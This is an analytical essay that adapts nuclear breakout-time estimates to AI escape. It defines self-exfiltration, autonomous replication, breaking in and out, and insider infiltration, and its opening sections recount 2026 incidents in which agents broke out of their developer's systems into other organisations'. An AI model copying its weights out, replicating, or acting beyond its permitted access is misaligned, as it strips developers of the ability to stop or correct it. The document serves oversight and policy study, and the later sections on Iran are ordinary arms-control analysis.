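# Estimating breakout time for AI systems escaping developer control

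## What breakout time means and what counts as an AI escape

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb if it pursued that goal directly, starting with the facilities and stocks it already has. The term became familiar through the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, which ended in a 2015 agreement meant to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year. Some writers on AI policy now want a similar estimate for AI. It could measure either how long an AI system would need to get out of its developer's control, or how long a company or state would need to build a system more capable than the rules allow.

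### Latent capability, breakout and sneak-out

A state has a latent capability when it has the means to do something prohibited but has not yet done it. Iran is the usual example. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had the technical competence to build a nuclear bomb, but that its leaders had not decided to build one. Breakout is the dash from latent capability to a defined end point that would follow such a decision. For a bomb, analysts usually take the end point to be a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, a benchmark amount set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

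Sneak-out means reaching the same end point through hidden facilities. Iran would be breaking out if it enriched uranium to weapons grade at a declared plant that inspectors visit, and sneaking out if it did so at a second plant they didn't know about. An estimate based on the declared plant is of little help with the hidden one, because outsiders don't know how many centrifuges the hidden plant holds or when they started running.

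Breakout time describes how quickly an actor could do something, without predicting whether it will. From May 2019 to June 2020, Iran's breakout time fell from about twelve months to somewhere between three and six, but the Arms Control Association notes that its leaders do not seem to have moved any closer to wanting a bomb. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, makes a similar distinction between tests of whether a model has a dangerous capability and tests of whether it tends to use its capabilities for harm. A breakout estimate for AI would use the first kind of test. It would give the time an escape would take if a system attempted one, but not the chance of an attempt.

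### The timing condition

Breakout time matters because of what other people can do before it runs out. Everything rests on one condition:

breakout time > detection time + time to decide and respond + margin

Detection time is the time from the prohibited act until someone able to respond knows of it. The response window is the rest of the breakout time, during which responders must both decide what to do and do it. The margin is extra time in case the estimate is wrong.

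Suppose a state's breakout time is twelve months, inspectors would need two months to detect and confirm a dash, and governments would need six more to agree on a response and carry it out. That leaves a margin of four months. If detection took seven months instead of two, the response would come a month too late, even though the breakout time would still be twelve months.

Breakout time alone is not enough to judge safety, because a fairly short one may be tolerable if detection is quick and the response is ready, and a long one may be useless if nobody is looking. Sneak-out is dangerous because, although it may be slower than a dash at a declared plant, it can delay detection until there is no time left to respond.

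For AI, the detection term may well be the weak one. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. If so, a developer could estimate well how long an escape would take and still not know whether the condition holds.

### Weights, compute and the ways a developer can lose a model

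A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Setting those numbers through training is very expensive. Running the finished model takes far less compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them, than training it did. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's consent. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the kind of inventory check that would reveal stolen uranium would not reveal a stolen model.

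Self-exfiltration is a model copying its own weights to computers outside its developer's control. By 2023, people had worried for years about AI systems getting loose, and researchers were already testing whether models could replicate on their own, help with weapons or persuade people. Jan Leike, who then co-led an OpenAI team working on the alignment of very capable AI, argued in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023) that the question to ask about the risk from a misaligned model, one whose aims depart from its developer's, was instead whether it could self-exfiltrate.

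In Leike's account, a developer controls a model if it can take the model down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. A model under control may still do harm, but the developer can stop it on noticing, which limits further harm. Once the model runs on someone else's server, the developer can only ask the people who run that server for help, and they may be slow to answer or may refuse. Leike also thought exfiltration was probably impossible to reverse, since copies and backups are easy to make and hard to track down. As a rule of thumb for the near future, then, a developer controls a model if the model is running on the developer's servers.

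Leike added that a model able to exfiltrate itself would not necessarily choose to. But its developer would then have to show that the model was aligned well enough not to try, which is harder than showing that it could not succeed. The post also says that self-exfiltration matters mainly for models whose weights are secret, because published weights are already outside the developer's control. Estimates of breakout time therefore don't apply to models with published weights.

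Weight theft, in which outside attackers or staff take the weights, is the older and more ordinary danger. Leike distinguished it from self-exfiltration, which is sensible when estimating times because human thieves and AI systems differ in skills, access and speed. In practice the two can overlap. Leike allowed that a person might instruct a model to exfiltrate itself, and *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes two such overlaps. Attackers might induce a model to send them its weights, or a model might move its weights on its own initiative to a less secure place, from which attackers then take them. An investigator could find it hard to tell afterwards which kind of event had occurred.

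The third term, autonomous replication, covers what happens once a model has free access to some weights. An AI system replicates autonomously when it obtains computers, runs copies of itself on them and keeps those copies running without human help. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research group Palisade, adds that the copies must be able to repeat the process. It concludes that nobody can contain such a system at a single point, because "every copy must be disabled."

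Replication and exfiltration can each occur without the other. A model with published weights could replicate without exfiltration, and stolen weights could sit on a disk for years without being replicated. Leike thought replication skills hardly mattered for a well-secured model, since they become relevant only after the weights are out. Leike also expected replication to be easier than exfiltration, because far more people could do the tasks it requires than could get a model's weights out of a leading laboratory. If that is right, a model may be able to replicate outside the laboratory well before it can exfiltrate its weights, and exfiltration would account for most of its escape time.

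### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

News reports in 2026 used "escape" and "rogue AI" for several kinds of event. Oliver Sourbut wrote *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) out of concern that people were talking past each other and might overreact to some incidents and dismiss others. The article distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut holds that the first two have already happened and that the other two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby."

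Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody's computer systems, through technical means or trickery. Human criminals do this every day, at enormous cost, but Sourbut regards the problem as largely manageable. Breaking out means leaving an enclosure. The two can happen in sequence. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) recounts how, in the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke out of OpenAI's infrastructure and then into other organisations'.

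Leike's rule of thumb helps show why a breakout of this sort can fall short of a full escape. An agent can gain access to other people's systems while its model still runs on the developer's servers. The agent is then acting far outside its permitted bounds, but the developer can still switch it off. The developer loses that option only when a copy of the model is running somewhere else.

Insider infiltration is the hardest case to time. If a system does its damage with permissions it already has, a clock that starts at the first unauthorised step may start very late. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) addresses a closely related danger. It urges organisations that use AI models in high-stakes settings, such as government agencies, to treat the models themselves as possible insider risks, because the models have authorised access to sensitive information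 and could misuse it.

Some security specialists object to the word "escape" even for the events that did take place. Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* quotes an expert who argued that people had set up a test that rewarded reaching an objective, deliberately relaxed some of the normal security controls, and underestimated how good the model would be at finding an unexpected route. On this view, the model did more or less as instructed, and poor containment is no evidence that an AI system chose to leave. That is a fair point about motive, and it should affect estimates of how likely a deliberate escape is. It matters less for estimating how long a system takes to get from a test environment to someone else's computers, which depends on its abilities and the barriers in its way. The same expert thought security professionals should take the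 ability on display seriously.

### Escape time and development time

Escape time is breakout time for an AI system. It runs from the system's first unauthorised step until copies exist that its developer can no longer shut down. For an agent working on a company's internal software, it might start when the agent opens a connection that its instructions forbid, and end when copies of the model are running on machines the company cannot reach. The actor is the AI system, and the obstacles are the company's security and whoever is watching the logs. The response, if one comes in time, is probably an engineer cutting off access or turning machines off.

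Development time is breakout time for a state or company, measured from permitted to prohibited AI capability. Suppose governments have agreed on a ceiling for AI systems, and a company with a permitted model secretly decides to use its chips to train a better one. Development time runs from that decision until a model above the ceiling exists, even if the model stays on the company's computers and follows its developers' instructions. The actors here are people, and their speed depends on how many chips and skilled researchers they have and how much their existing models can help. Inspectors or intelligence agencies would have to detect the effort, and governments would have to respond.

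Published proposals to borrow the idea from arms control mostly concern development time. They would set a limit low enough that even a skilled and well-funded team starting there would need a chosen length of time to build a dangerous system, so that others could catch it first. This resembles the Iranian case much more closely than an AI escape does, because the worry there was also that a government might one day decide to go further than an agreement allowed. A limit designed to give a year's warning of a cheating company does not guarantee any particular amount of warning of an escaping model, because even a model well under the limit might get out quickly if its developer's security were bad.

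The two quantities are connected in one way. A group that obtains a leading model's weights, either by theft or because the model escaped, no longer has to develop a model that capable itself, so an escape at one company can shorten development time for everyone who gets a copy.

### Where the clock should stop

Nuclear analysts can define the end point of breakout by a weight of material, but the Arms Control Association complains that public debate often confuses the time needed to make the material with the time needed to build a usable weapon. An Israeli assessment leaked in June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months for the first and about two years for the second. AI escape has no comparable agreed quantity, and at least four different events could reasonably count as its end point.

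The earliest endpoint is the arrival of one copy of the weights on an outside computer. Leike's point about irreversibility is the reason for choosing it. If nobody can be sure of recovering every copy, that arrival is the last event a developer can prevent by its own efforts. But a stored file does nothing by itself, and a developer that counted every leak as a completed escape would treat stolen weights that never ran the same as a model running outside its control.

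Under a stricter test, an AI has escaped only once a copy is running outside the developer's systems. To run one, the AI or a thief needs chips and working software as well as the model file. At that point the developer has lost control in Leike's sense, but humanity has not, because the owner of the machines can still turn them off.

Escape can also mean that a copy sustains itself, which requires paying for computers. Leike thought an escaped model might find an economic niche that covered its cloud bills, possibly through crime, while falling steadily behind the newer models that laboratories were building. An early OpenAI risk framework included a similar criterion in its "critical" level for model autonomy. As quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), that level covered a model that could "profitably survive and replicate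 in the wild" with minimal instruction, exfiltrate itself under prevailing security, or do AI research entirely by itself. A model might meet these three criteria years apart, and the last is closer to a development threshold than to an escape. Self-sufficiency is also hard to time. A copy that has paid its bills for a week may fail the next, so there is no obvious moment of completion.

The last candidate is copies that nobody can remove. This is perhaps what most people fear when they hear the word "escape", but it is the hardest of the four to estimate because it depends on the pursuers as much as on the model. Two analysts who agree about everything an AI system can do could still give different times if one expects cloud companies to cooperate within hours and the other expects weeks of argument. This candidate also mixes the time an escape takes with the time a response takes, which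 the timing condition treats as separate quantities. Escape time ends when the developer can no longer shut down the copies. That point is closer to the running copy than to the irremovable one, so others may still be able to respond after it.

One way around this difficulty is to grade incidents instead of setting a single threshold for escape. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents from the summer of 2026, involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, at Level 2 of the institute's scale for loss of control. A scale allows for partial failures, which an all-or-nothing definition of escape would either miss or exaggerate. But the scale doesn't measure time, and a regulator who wanted to estimate breakout time would still have to choose which level counts as breakout.

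## How nuclear analysts calculate breakout time

### Warning time before the Iran debate

The idea behind breakout estimates goes back to 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. That March, a board of consultants to the State Department proposed a system of international control in its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. The report is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board. The consultants wanted any nation's first steps toward atomic war to set off unambiguous danger signals, which "must flash early enough" for other nations to act.

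They did not believe inspectors could give such warning while nations ran their own dangerous plants. They proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and that nations keep only the safer work. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a violation, and nobody would need to prove what the uranium was for. Detection would take almost no time for any operation that outsiders could see.

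The consultants also estimated how long the warning would last. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a nation that seized the authority's plants on its own soil would need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to influence a war. If a nation instead took material from one of the safer power reactors, the consultants thought it might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. These estimates are hard to compare because the first is for a militarily useful arsenal and the second is for only a few bombs. To preserve the delay, the consultants wanted to keep stocks of quickly convertible material as small as possible.

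The longer estimate depended on the consultants' expectation that nuclear material could be "denatured", or spoiled for use in weapons, so that a nation would need a major effort to make it usable again. Scientists from the wartime bomb project qualified that claim almost immediately. The Soviet Union then rejected the American plan based on the report, and governments came to rely on inspecting national facilities, which the consultants had thought unworkable.

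In 1976 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in *Foreign Policy* that within about ten years many countries could "come within hours of a bomb" without plainly breaking any agreement. Inspectors looked for diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use. But a state could stockpile separated plutonium for a civilian programme without diverting any until it decided to build a weapon, and by then very little work would remain. Wohlstetter argued that safeguards had to detect a government's approach to a bomb early enough for other governments to respond. By that standard, no inspection system could effectively safeguard material that was only days or hours from use in a weapon.

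Wohlstetter did not assume that a state close to having a bomb would build one. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that a dozen or more states might need only about six years to acquire nuclear weapons, but in the 22 years after Britain's first test, only three more countries tested a nuclear weapon. Wohlstetter thought such predictions failed because forecasters assumed that states able to build bombs would do so, and ignored the reasons those states might have for not building them.

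### The IAEA's quantities and times

Inspectors needed numbers to schedule inspections, but the IAEA's agreements with states called for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material without defining either phrase. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) describes how an advisory group of technical experts supplied figures in 1977. The group intended them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

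The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. The amounts for uranium count only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. They are 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms in low enriched uranium, which is less than one-fifth uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses. Cochran, whose organisation had long pressed for lower values, thought the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were much too high.

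The IAEA's second number is conversion time, the time needed to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimates assume that the state already has all the facilities, has tested its processes with substitute materials, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the finished device.

The IAEA derived timeliness goals from the conversion times. These goals are targets for how soon inspectors should discover that a significant quantity is missing. The goals below come from the glossary's 2001 edition, as quoted by Cochran, and the conversion times come from the 2022 edition.

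| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals determine how often inspectors should visit. If inspectors check a store of separated plutonium on the first of each month and the state removes a significant quantity on the second, the loss can go unnoticed for about a month. With yearly visits, it could go unnoticed for almost a year, many times longer than the state would need to make weapon parts. A yearly visit is easier to defend for low enriched uranium, because the state would still have to enrich it further. In general, the gap between visits should be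 no longer than about the conversion time.

The IAEA's goals don't quite follow this rule. Each goal in the table is at least as long as the slowest conversion time beside it, so a well-prepared state could finish before the next scheduled check. Cochran found this puzzling for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, where the conversion estimate of days or weeks seemed reasonable but the goal was a month. The agency also inspected less often than these goals required, because it had limited resources and faced resistance from member states.

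Cochran's more serious criticism is that even prompt detection would come too late for such material. Seven to ten days is too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for the IAEA's staff to write a report and its board to refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Cochran is making Wohlstetter's point with numbers. More frequent inspections can shorten detection time, but they can't leave enough time to respond if the whole process takes a week. The only remedy is to keep states from holding material so close to usable form.

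"Detection time" in the glossary is a planning figure for how much time is available to detect a violation. In the timing condition, it means the time detection actually takes, which could be longer.

The IAEA has since moved toward a separate plan for each state. Its analysts still use the significant quantity as their unit. They map how the state could acquire one, without judging whether it intends to, and then set targets such as a required probability of detecting a diversion within a given period.

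### The separative-work calculation

Conversion time starts with material that a state already has. The debate about Iran concerned an earlier stage. Iran had enrichment plants and low enriched uranium but no weapon-grade uranium, so analysts asked how quickly the plants could produce some. By 2005, "breakout" already described a state openly taking over an inspected enrichment plant to make weapon-grade uranium. Cochran quotes the analyst Marvin Miller, who used the term this way and distinguished it from secretly misusing a declared plant or building a hidden one.

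Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, published a simple version of the calculation in 2015, in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium contains more than 90 percent. Analysts measure the effort of getting from one to the other in separative work units. Heinonen put the effort for one significant quantity, starting from natural uranium, at about 5,000 units. Iran had about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges running, each of which did between 0.75 and 1 unit of work a year. The calculation is a division:

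time = work required ÷ (number of machines × work per machine per year)

At one unit per machine, 5,000 divided by 9,000 is about 0.56 of a year, which gives Heinonen's result of six to seven months. Heinonen chose the top of the performance range. At the bottom, 0.75 units, the same machines would take almost nine months, more than two months longer.

Starting from uranium that Iran had already enriched to 3.5 percent would cut Heinonen's estimate to three months. This surprises many people, because 3.5 percent sounds very far from 90. But enrichment consists of removing unwanted atoms, and most of them go early. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. At 3.5 percent, those seven sit among 200 atoms, so the plant has already removed 800. To reach weapon grade it has to remove only about 190 more. (A real plant also loses some uranium-235 in its waste, which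 this picture ignores.)

Simon Henderson writes in a later Washington Institute explainer that a state starting with uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, the limit under the 2015 agreement, has a little over a third of the enrichment work left, and one starting at just under 20 percent has about a tenth left. A state can therefore shorten its breakout time a great deal without adding centrifuges, by stockpiling partly enriched uranium that it can justify as reactor fuel. Heinonen called the slow version of this "creep-out".

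A second calculation for the same plant shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. In 2015 the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, also started with about 9,000 machines. It assumed that a bomb would need less material, and so only about 4,000 units of work, but that each machine did 0.79 units a year instead of one. These two differences nearly cancel out, so the result from natural uranium, 6.8 months, is very close to Heinonen's partly by coincidence. With partly enriched stock, however, the Wisconsin Project's answer is 1.6 months, about half of Heinonen's. Heinonen did not publish the working behind the three-month figure, so it is hard to say exactly why the two answers differ.

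Heinonen then compared the result with the time that inspectors and governments would need. If Iran made no effort to hide a violation, the IAEA would notice within about two weeks at worst, and its board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran did try to hide it, the agency would depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse, and a second round would take at least another month. That would leave only three or four months for other countries to respond.

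### A realistic minimum, not a best guess

Analysts could repeat the calculation whenever the IAEA published a new inventory, and their estimates of breakout time kept getting shorter in the years before 2013. The Wisconsin Project's records show no centrifuges enriching uranium at Iran's main plant in February 2007 and more than 9,000 in August 2013. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, found that breakout time had been falling since 2009 and was near one month by the autumn of 2013. The Arms Control Association puts it at two to three months at roughly the same time. Both estimates show an urgent problem, but a government that needed six weeks to respond would have had enough time only if the Arms Control Association's estimate was right.

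Some of the disagreement comes from what the estimates are meant to represent. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard (2020) describe the Institute's figure as a "realistic minimum", or credible worst case. They say explicitly that it is not a best or average estimate, because they thought the uncertainties about Iran's programme were too large and nobody could assign probabilities to all the ways a breakout might go.

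A minimum is more useful than an average for planning a response. Suppose a dash could take three to nine months, with an average of six, and a government prepares a response that takes five. The response is fast enough for an average dash but too slow for any dash shorter than five months. To be confident of responding in time, the government has to plan for a dash of close to three months. That minimum would be a poor prediction of how long a dash would actually take, since most would take longer.

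A worst-case estimate can also be too pessimistic to be useful. The simplest calculations treat a plant as an ideal arrangement of machines that never break down, and Albright and Burkhard argue that this seriously underestimates the time a programme like Iran's would need. Henderson similarly cautions that the spreadsheet used in the Washington Institute explainer assumes perfect performance. Albright and Burkhard's institute corrected for this using several years of computer simulations run with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia. Its estimates allow for breakage and known inefficiencies, but not for every kind of delay Iran had run into, because a programme that had struggled in the past might do better next time. Albright and Burkhard propose that a worst case be consistent with what is known about the programme, and that analysts not invent difficulties for it.

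Their estimate for February 2020 was 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. The short end assumes that most of Iran's usable stock was enriched to 4.5 percent and that Iran lost no time setting up. The long end assumes 3.5 percent and about three weeks of preparation. The two ends reflect different assumptions, so the range doesn't measure the odds of different outcomes. The 3.8 months that newspapers might quote as the "minimum" is the average of two minimum estimates, so a cautious planner would use 3.1.

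### What the number leaves out

The largest omission from breakout time is weapon-building, which involves turning the uranium into metal parts, building a working device and, for a missile warhead, making the device fit. According to the Arms Control Association, former US officials have said this could take about a year, which is less than the leaked Israeli assessment implied. Henderson notes that others assume Iran may already have done most of this work. Opinions about weapon-building therefore vary much more than published breakout times do.

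Albright and Burkhard defend ending breakout time when a state has the material for a bomb, even though much work remains, because producing the material is the last step outsiders can expect to see. Enrichment needs large plants, and inspectors can measure what goes in and out of declared ones. A state could build the weapon itself at small secret sites, doing some of the work years in advance, and other countries might learn of it only when the state tested a bomb. To be sure of stopping the state, they have to act before it has the material.

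The Arms Control Association accepts that the later steps are easier to hide but thinks there would still be time to intervene during them. It worries that treating breakout as the deadline makes the threat look more immediate than it is and could be used to justify a military strike. It also doubts that any state would break out for one bomb, because a single untested weapon is a weak deterrent. A state that wanted several would need more material, which would take longer and give inspectors more chances to notice. These are reasonable objections to using breakout time to forecast Iranian behaviour, but they are weaker against using it as a cautious planning figure.

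The standard estimate also leaves out hidden plants. Albright and Burkhard separately calculated a breakout time of 3.1 months for a hidden plant with 3,000 of Iran's more advanced centrifuges. But they had to assume the number of machines, because neither the IAEA nor the 2015 agreement had established how many Iran had made. Past surprises listed by Heinonen suggest that this omission matters. The Soviet centrifuge programme escaped detection for years despite intense intelligence efforts, and a Syrian reactor and a North Korean centrifuge plant also surprised outsiders.

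### Why the calculation is possible at all

Despite these gaps, analysts with different politics could work from the same public data, and their estimates were usually within a few months of one another. This was largely because uranium can be measured. The IAEA weighed Iran's stock and reported it every quarter, to a tenth of a kilogram, along with the number of centrifuges installed.

Analysts also knew how fast the centrifuges worked. The Arms Control Association points out that more than a decade of IAEA reports had established the performance of Iran's first-generation centrifuge fairly well, and that the United States reportedly ran a set of the same machines to test its assumptions. Estimates for newer models were less certain because they lacked such a record. In 2013 the Institute estimated that one advanced centrifuge did between three and five units of work a year, so its breakout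 estimate for a hidden plant full of them ranged from 2.2 to 4.5 months. Heinonen used five units for that machine in 2015, while Albright and Burkhard, who had operating data, later used about 3.6.

Finally, analysts shared an end point, the significant quantity, though they had no scientific proof that it was the right one. It began as a committee's provisional figure, and people still apply it a little differently. Heinonen counts 27 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium as one significant quantity, while the Institute uses 25. This difference changes the estimated breakout time by less than a tenth. The Wisconsin Project assumes a smaller bomb, which changes the estimate by about a fifth. Readers can correct for either difference because analysts print their assumptions next to their results.

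## How the Iran agreement used a one-year estimate

In the 2015 agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, most of them for ten to fifteen years, in exchange for relief from economic sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. American negotiators used breakout time to decide how tight the limits on uranium enrichment had to be, and members of Congress then used it to judge the agreement.

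### Working back from a year

John Kerry, the US secretary of state, promised that the agreement would lengthen Iran's breakout time from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year". Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, an explainer by a former coordinator at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, reports that the negotiators had instructions to lengthen the breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. It explains that they could allow Iran a looser limit on one input to the calculation (uranium, enrichment level or centrifuges) if Iran accepted a tight enough limit on another.

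The main trade-off was between centrifuges and uranium: the more centrifuges Iran kept, the less uranium it could have on hand. In February 2015, the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) wrote that the United States had first proposed a limit of 1,500 first-generation centrifuges, but that press reports by then put the likely number between 4,000 and 6,500. The Institute for Science and International Security, cited by FPRI, had calculated that 6,000 centrifuges and 500 kilograms of low enriched uranium would give a breakout time of one year. The final agreement set slightly lower limits on both. The table draws on Defense One and on *Uranium*, a chapter from a guide to the agreement.

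| | Before the agreement | Under the agreement | Duration of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 9,900, of 19,500 installed | 5,060, all first-generation | 10 years |
| Highest enrichment level | Nearly 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 12,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Fordow, an underground plant | About 700 centrifuges enriching | No uranium allowed | 15 years |

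A rough calculation shows where the one-year estimate comes from. Heinonen estimates that one bomb's worth of material takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work. If 5,060 machines each did one unit a year, they would need almost exactly a year. Using the permitted 300 kilograms of uranium would shorten that, because that uranium is already partly enriched. But *Uranium* notes that Iran had not arranged its machines to make weapon-grade uranium, which would slow production.

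### Why a year seemed long enough

The choice of one year was partly political. Gary Samore, who coordinated arms control policy in Barack Obama's first term, said that negotiators needed that figure "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies".

Still, a year leaves a reasonable amount of time under the timing condition. Heinonen thought confirming a violation Iran was trying to hide could take about three months of environmental sampling. The agreement's dispute procedure would take another 30 days, leaving about eight months for governments to apply pressure or prepare an attack. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* used the 30-day procedure to work out a minimum breakout time. If Iran could break out in four weeks or less, it could finish before the other parties had completed the procedure. The Center thought two to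 three months might be tolerable, since the 2013 interim deal had aimed for a breakout time of that length.

FPRI questioned whether the additional months were worth much. It thought the United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb Iran's enrichment plants, so the rest of the year would matter only if Iran's leaders could be persuaded to abandon a breakout they had already begun. FPRI doubted they could, and suggested that the prospect of a prompt attack might do more to deter them from starting. David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, disagreed, arguing that if breakout time were short, military force would be the only response available.

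Later events partly support both views. In June 2025 Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's working enrichment plants in a 12-day campaign, so FPRI was right about how little time bombing takes. But the bombing left Iran's most dangerous uranium unaccounted for. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran had shipped enriched uranium to Russia (Bunn, 2026, *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*). The months that FPRI thought unnecessary were meant to allow time for that kind of solution.

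### What inspectors contributed

The one-year estimate depended on inspectors to supply its inputs. For example, they had to check that Iran's uranium stock stayed within the 300-kilogram limit. According to Defense One, inspectors were at the enrichment plants and uranium stores every day and could also ask to visit undeclared sites they had reason to suspect. Their presence also shortened detection time, because other governments would quickly learn if Iran started installing thousands of centrifuges or expelled the inspectors.

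The agreement also extended monitoring to the factories that made centrifuges, as a precaution against sneak-out, because a hidden enrichment plant would need machines. Iran had to store its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring and use them as spares. It could not make new first-generation machines unless the reserve fell below 500. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defended this arrangement against people who wanted Iran to destroy the surplus. Without spares, Iran would have demanded a factory to replace broken machines, and inspectors would have had to distinguish permitted production from production for a secret plant. With the spares in storage, almost any new production would be suspicious in itself. The American consultants of 1946 had wanted to treat uranium mines the same way.

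### A year that was due to shrink

The limit on centrifuges was to loosen after ten years, and breakout time would then fall even if Iran complied fully. It was hard to say how far, because the schedule was in an unpublished plan that Iran gave to the IAEA and the governments involved. Obama said in 2015 that by years 13 to 15 breakout time would have shrunk "almost down to zero". The Bipartisan Policy Center, working from the public text, estimated about ten weeks from year 13 and less than three weeks after year 16. *Uranium* includes conflicting estimates for year 15. Some contributors expected two to three months, about what Iran had before the agreement, and others expected a few weeks if Iran could perfect its newer machines.

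The Associated Press obtained the plan in July 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) used it to make a better estimate. By the end of year 13, around 2029, Iran intended to have 2,500 to 3,500 more advanced centrifuges, along with one production-scale group of each of its two newest models. The Institute multiplied the number of each machine by its expected performance and got a total of about 14,600 units of work a year, roughly three times what Iran's 5,060 old machines could do. It then divided the official 12-month estimate by three to get four months.

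A year earlier the Institute had estimated six months, based on conversations with American and European officials. It revised the figure because it had more detailed data, but the new estimate was still preliminary. The Institute acknowledged that simple scaling may underestimate breakout time, and that the newest centrifuge had not yet enriched any uranium. In its plan, Iran also called the limits a "voluntary commitment", and the Institute worried that Iran might speed up the schedule and leave the other parties without a clear remedy.

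Critics treated the expiry dates as the agreement's main defect. *Uranium* counters that without an agreement, Iran could have expanded faster and cut breakout time to weeks or days much sooner. Iran did nearly that after the agreement began to fail, years before the limits would have expired.

### Could Iran bring back its stored centrifuges?

Writing in the *New York Times* while the final text was still being negotiated, Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, criticized the one-year estimate. He called it "laughable" to assume that a government rushing to make a bomb would use only its 5,060 permitted centrifuges and leave some 14,000 others in storage.

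The Brookings reply was not a neutral assessment, since it came from someone who had worked on the American government's fact sheet on the 2013 interim deal. It agreed that Iran would try to use the stored machines but argued that installing them would take too long. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and about 6,000 in the following year, so even at its fastest it had not installed 13,000 in two years. Carelessly installed centrifuges also tend to break, and inspectors would almost certainly notice the work.

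This answer is good for the old machines but weaker for the roughly 1,000 second-generation centrifuges that Iran also had to store, each of which did nearly four times as much work. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that bringing these back would cut breakout time from twelve months to seven, and thought Iran would probably do so in a real breakout. The official figure was based on the assumption that it would not. FPRI had raised a related doubt about plans to disable stored equipment. North Korea had reversed similar measures faster than expected, and the Institute could not think of any method that would take more than six months to undo. Seven months was therefore a better figure than twelve for a planner who wanted a realistic minimum, and would still have left about three months after Heinonen's sampling and the dispute procedure.

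Kuperman also argued that Iran could keep large amounts of uranium in solid form and turn it back into gas within weeks. The final text dealt with this by applying the 300-kilogram limit to every chemical form, except for uranium already made into reactor fuel. His other argument was that Iran might need less uranium for a bomb than the IAEA's significant quantity. Brookings considered this his most important point, but replied that a country risking so much on its first bomb would probably not economise on material.

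### What the estimate missed

Disablement was one of seven objections that FPRI raised. Like the Arms Control Association, FPRI doubted that Iran would break out for a single bomb, which implies that a serious breakout would take longer than the official figure. Most of the other objections imply that it could take less time, or that its length was irrelevant.

FPRI suspected that Iran had more centrifuges than inspectors knew of. Heinonen had said there might be thousands of second-generation machines, or parts for them, outside the declared plants. Monitoring the factories would help detect new production but could not reveal any machines Iran had already made and hidden. JINSA's *Iran Baseline Report* (2026) still criticizes the agreement for never fully accounting for Iran's capacity to make weapons material.

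FPRI also disliked relying on a small stockpile, because Iran had to keep giving up uranium for its breakout time to stay the same. If Iran stopped, perhaps blaming a technical fault or a delayed shipment, its breakout time would fall. FPRI predicted that Iran might do this to extract concessions, assuming that nobody would start a war over inaction. In 2019 Iran did let its stock grow past the limit to pressure other governments, though openly and only after the United States had left the agreement.

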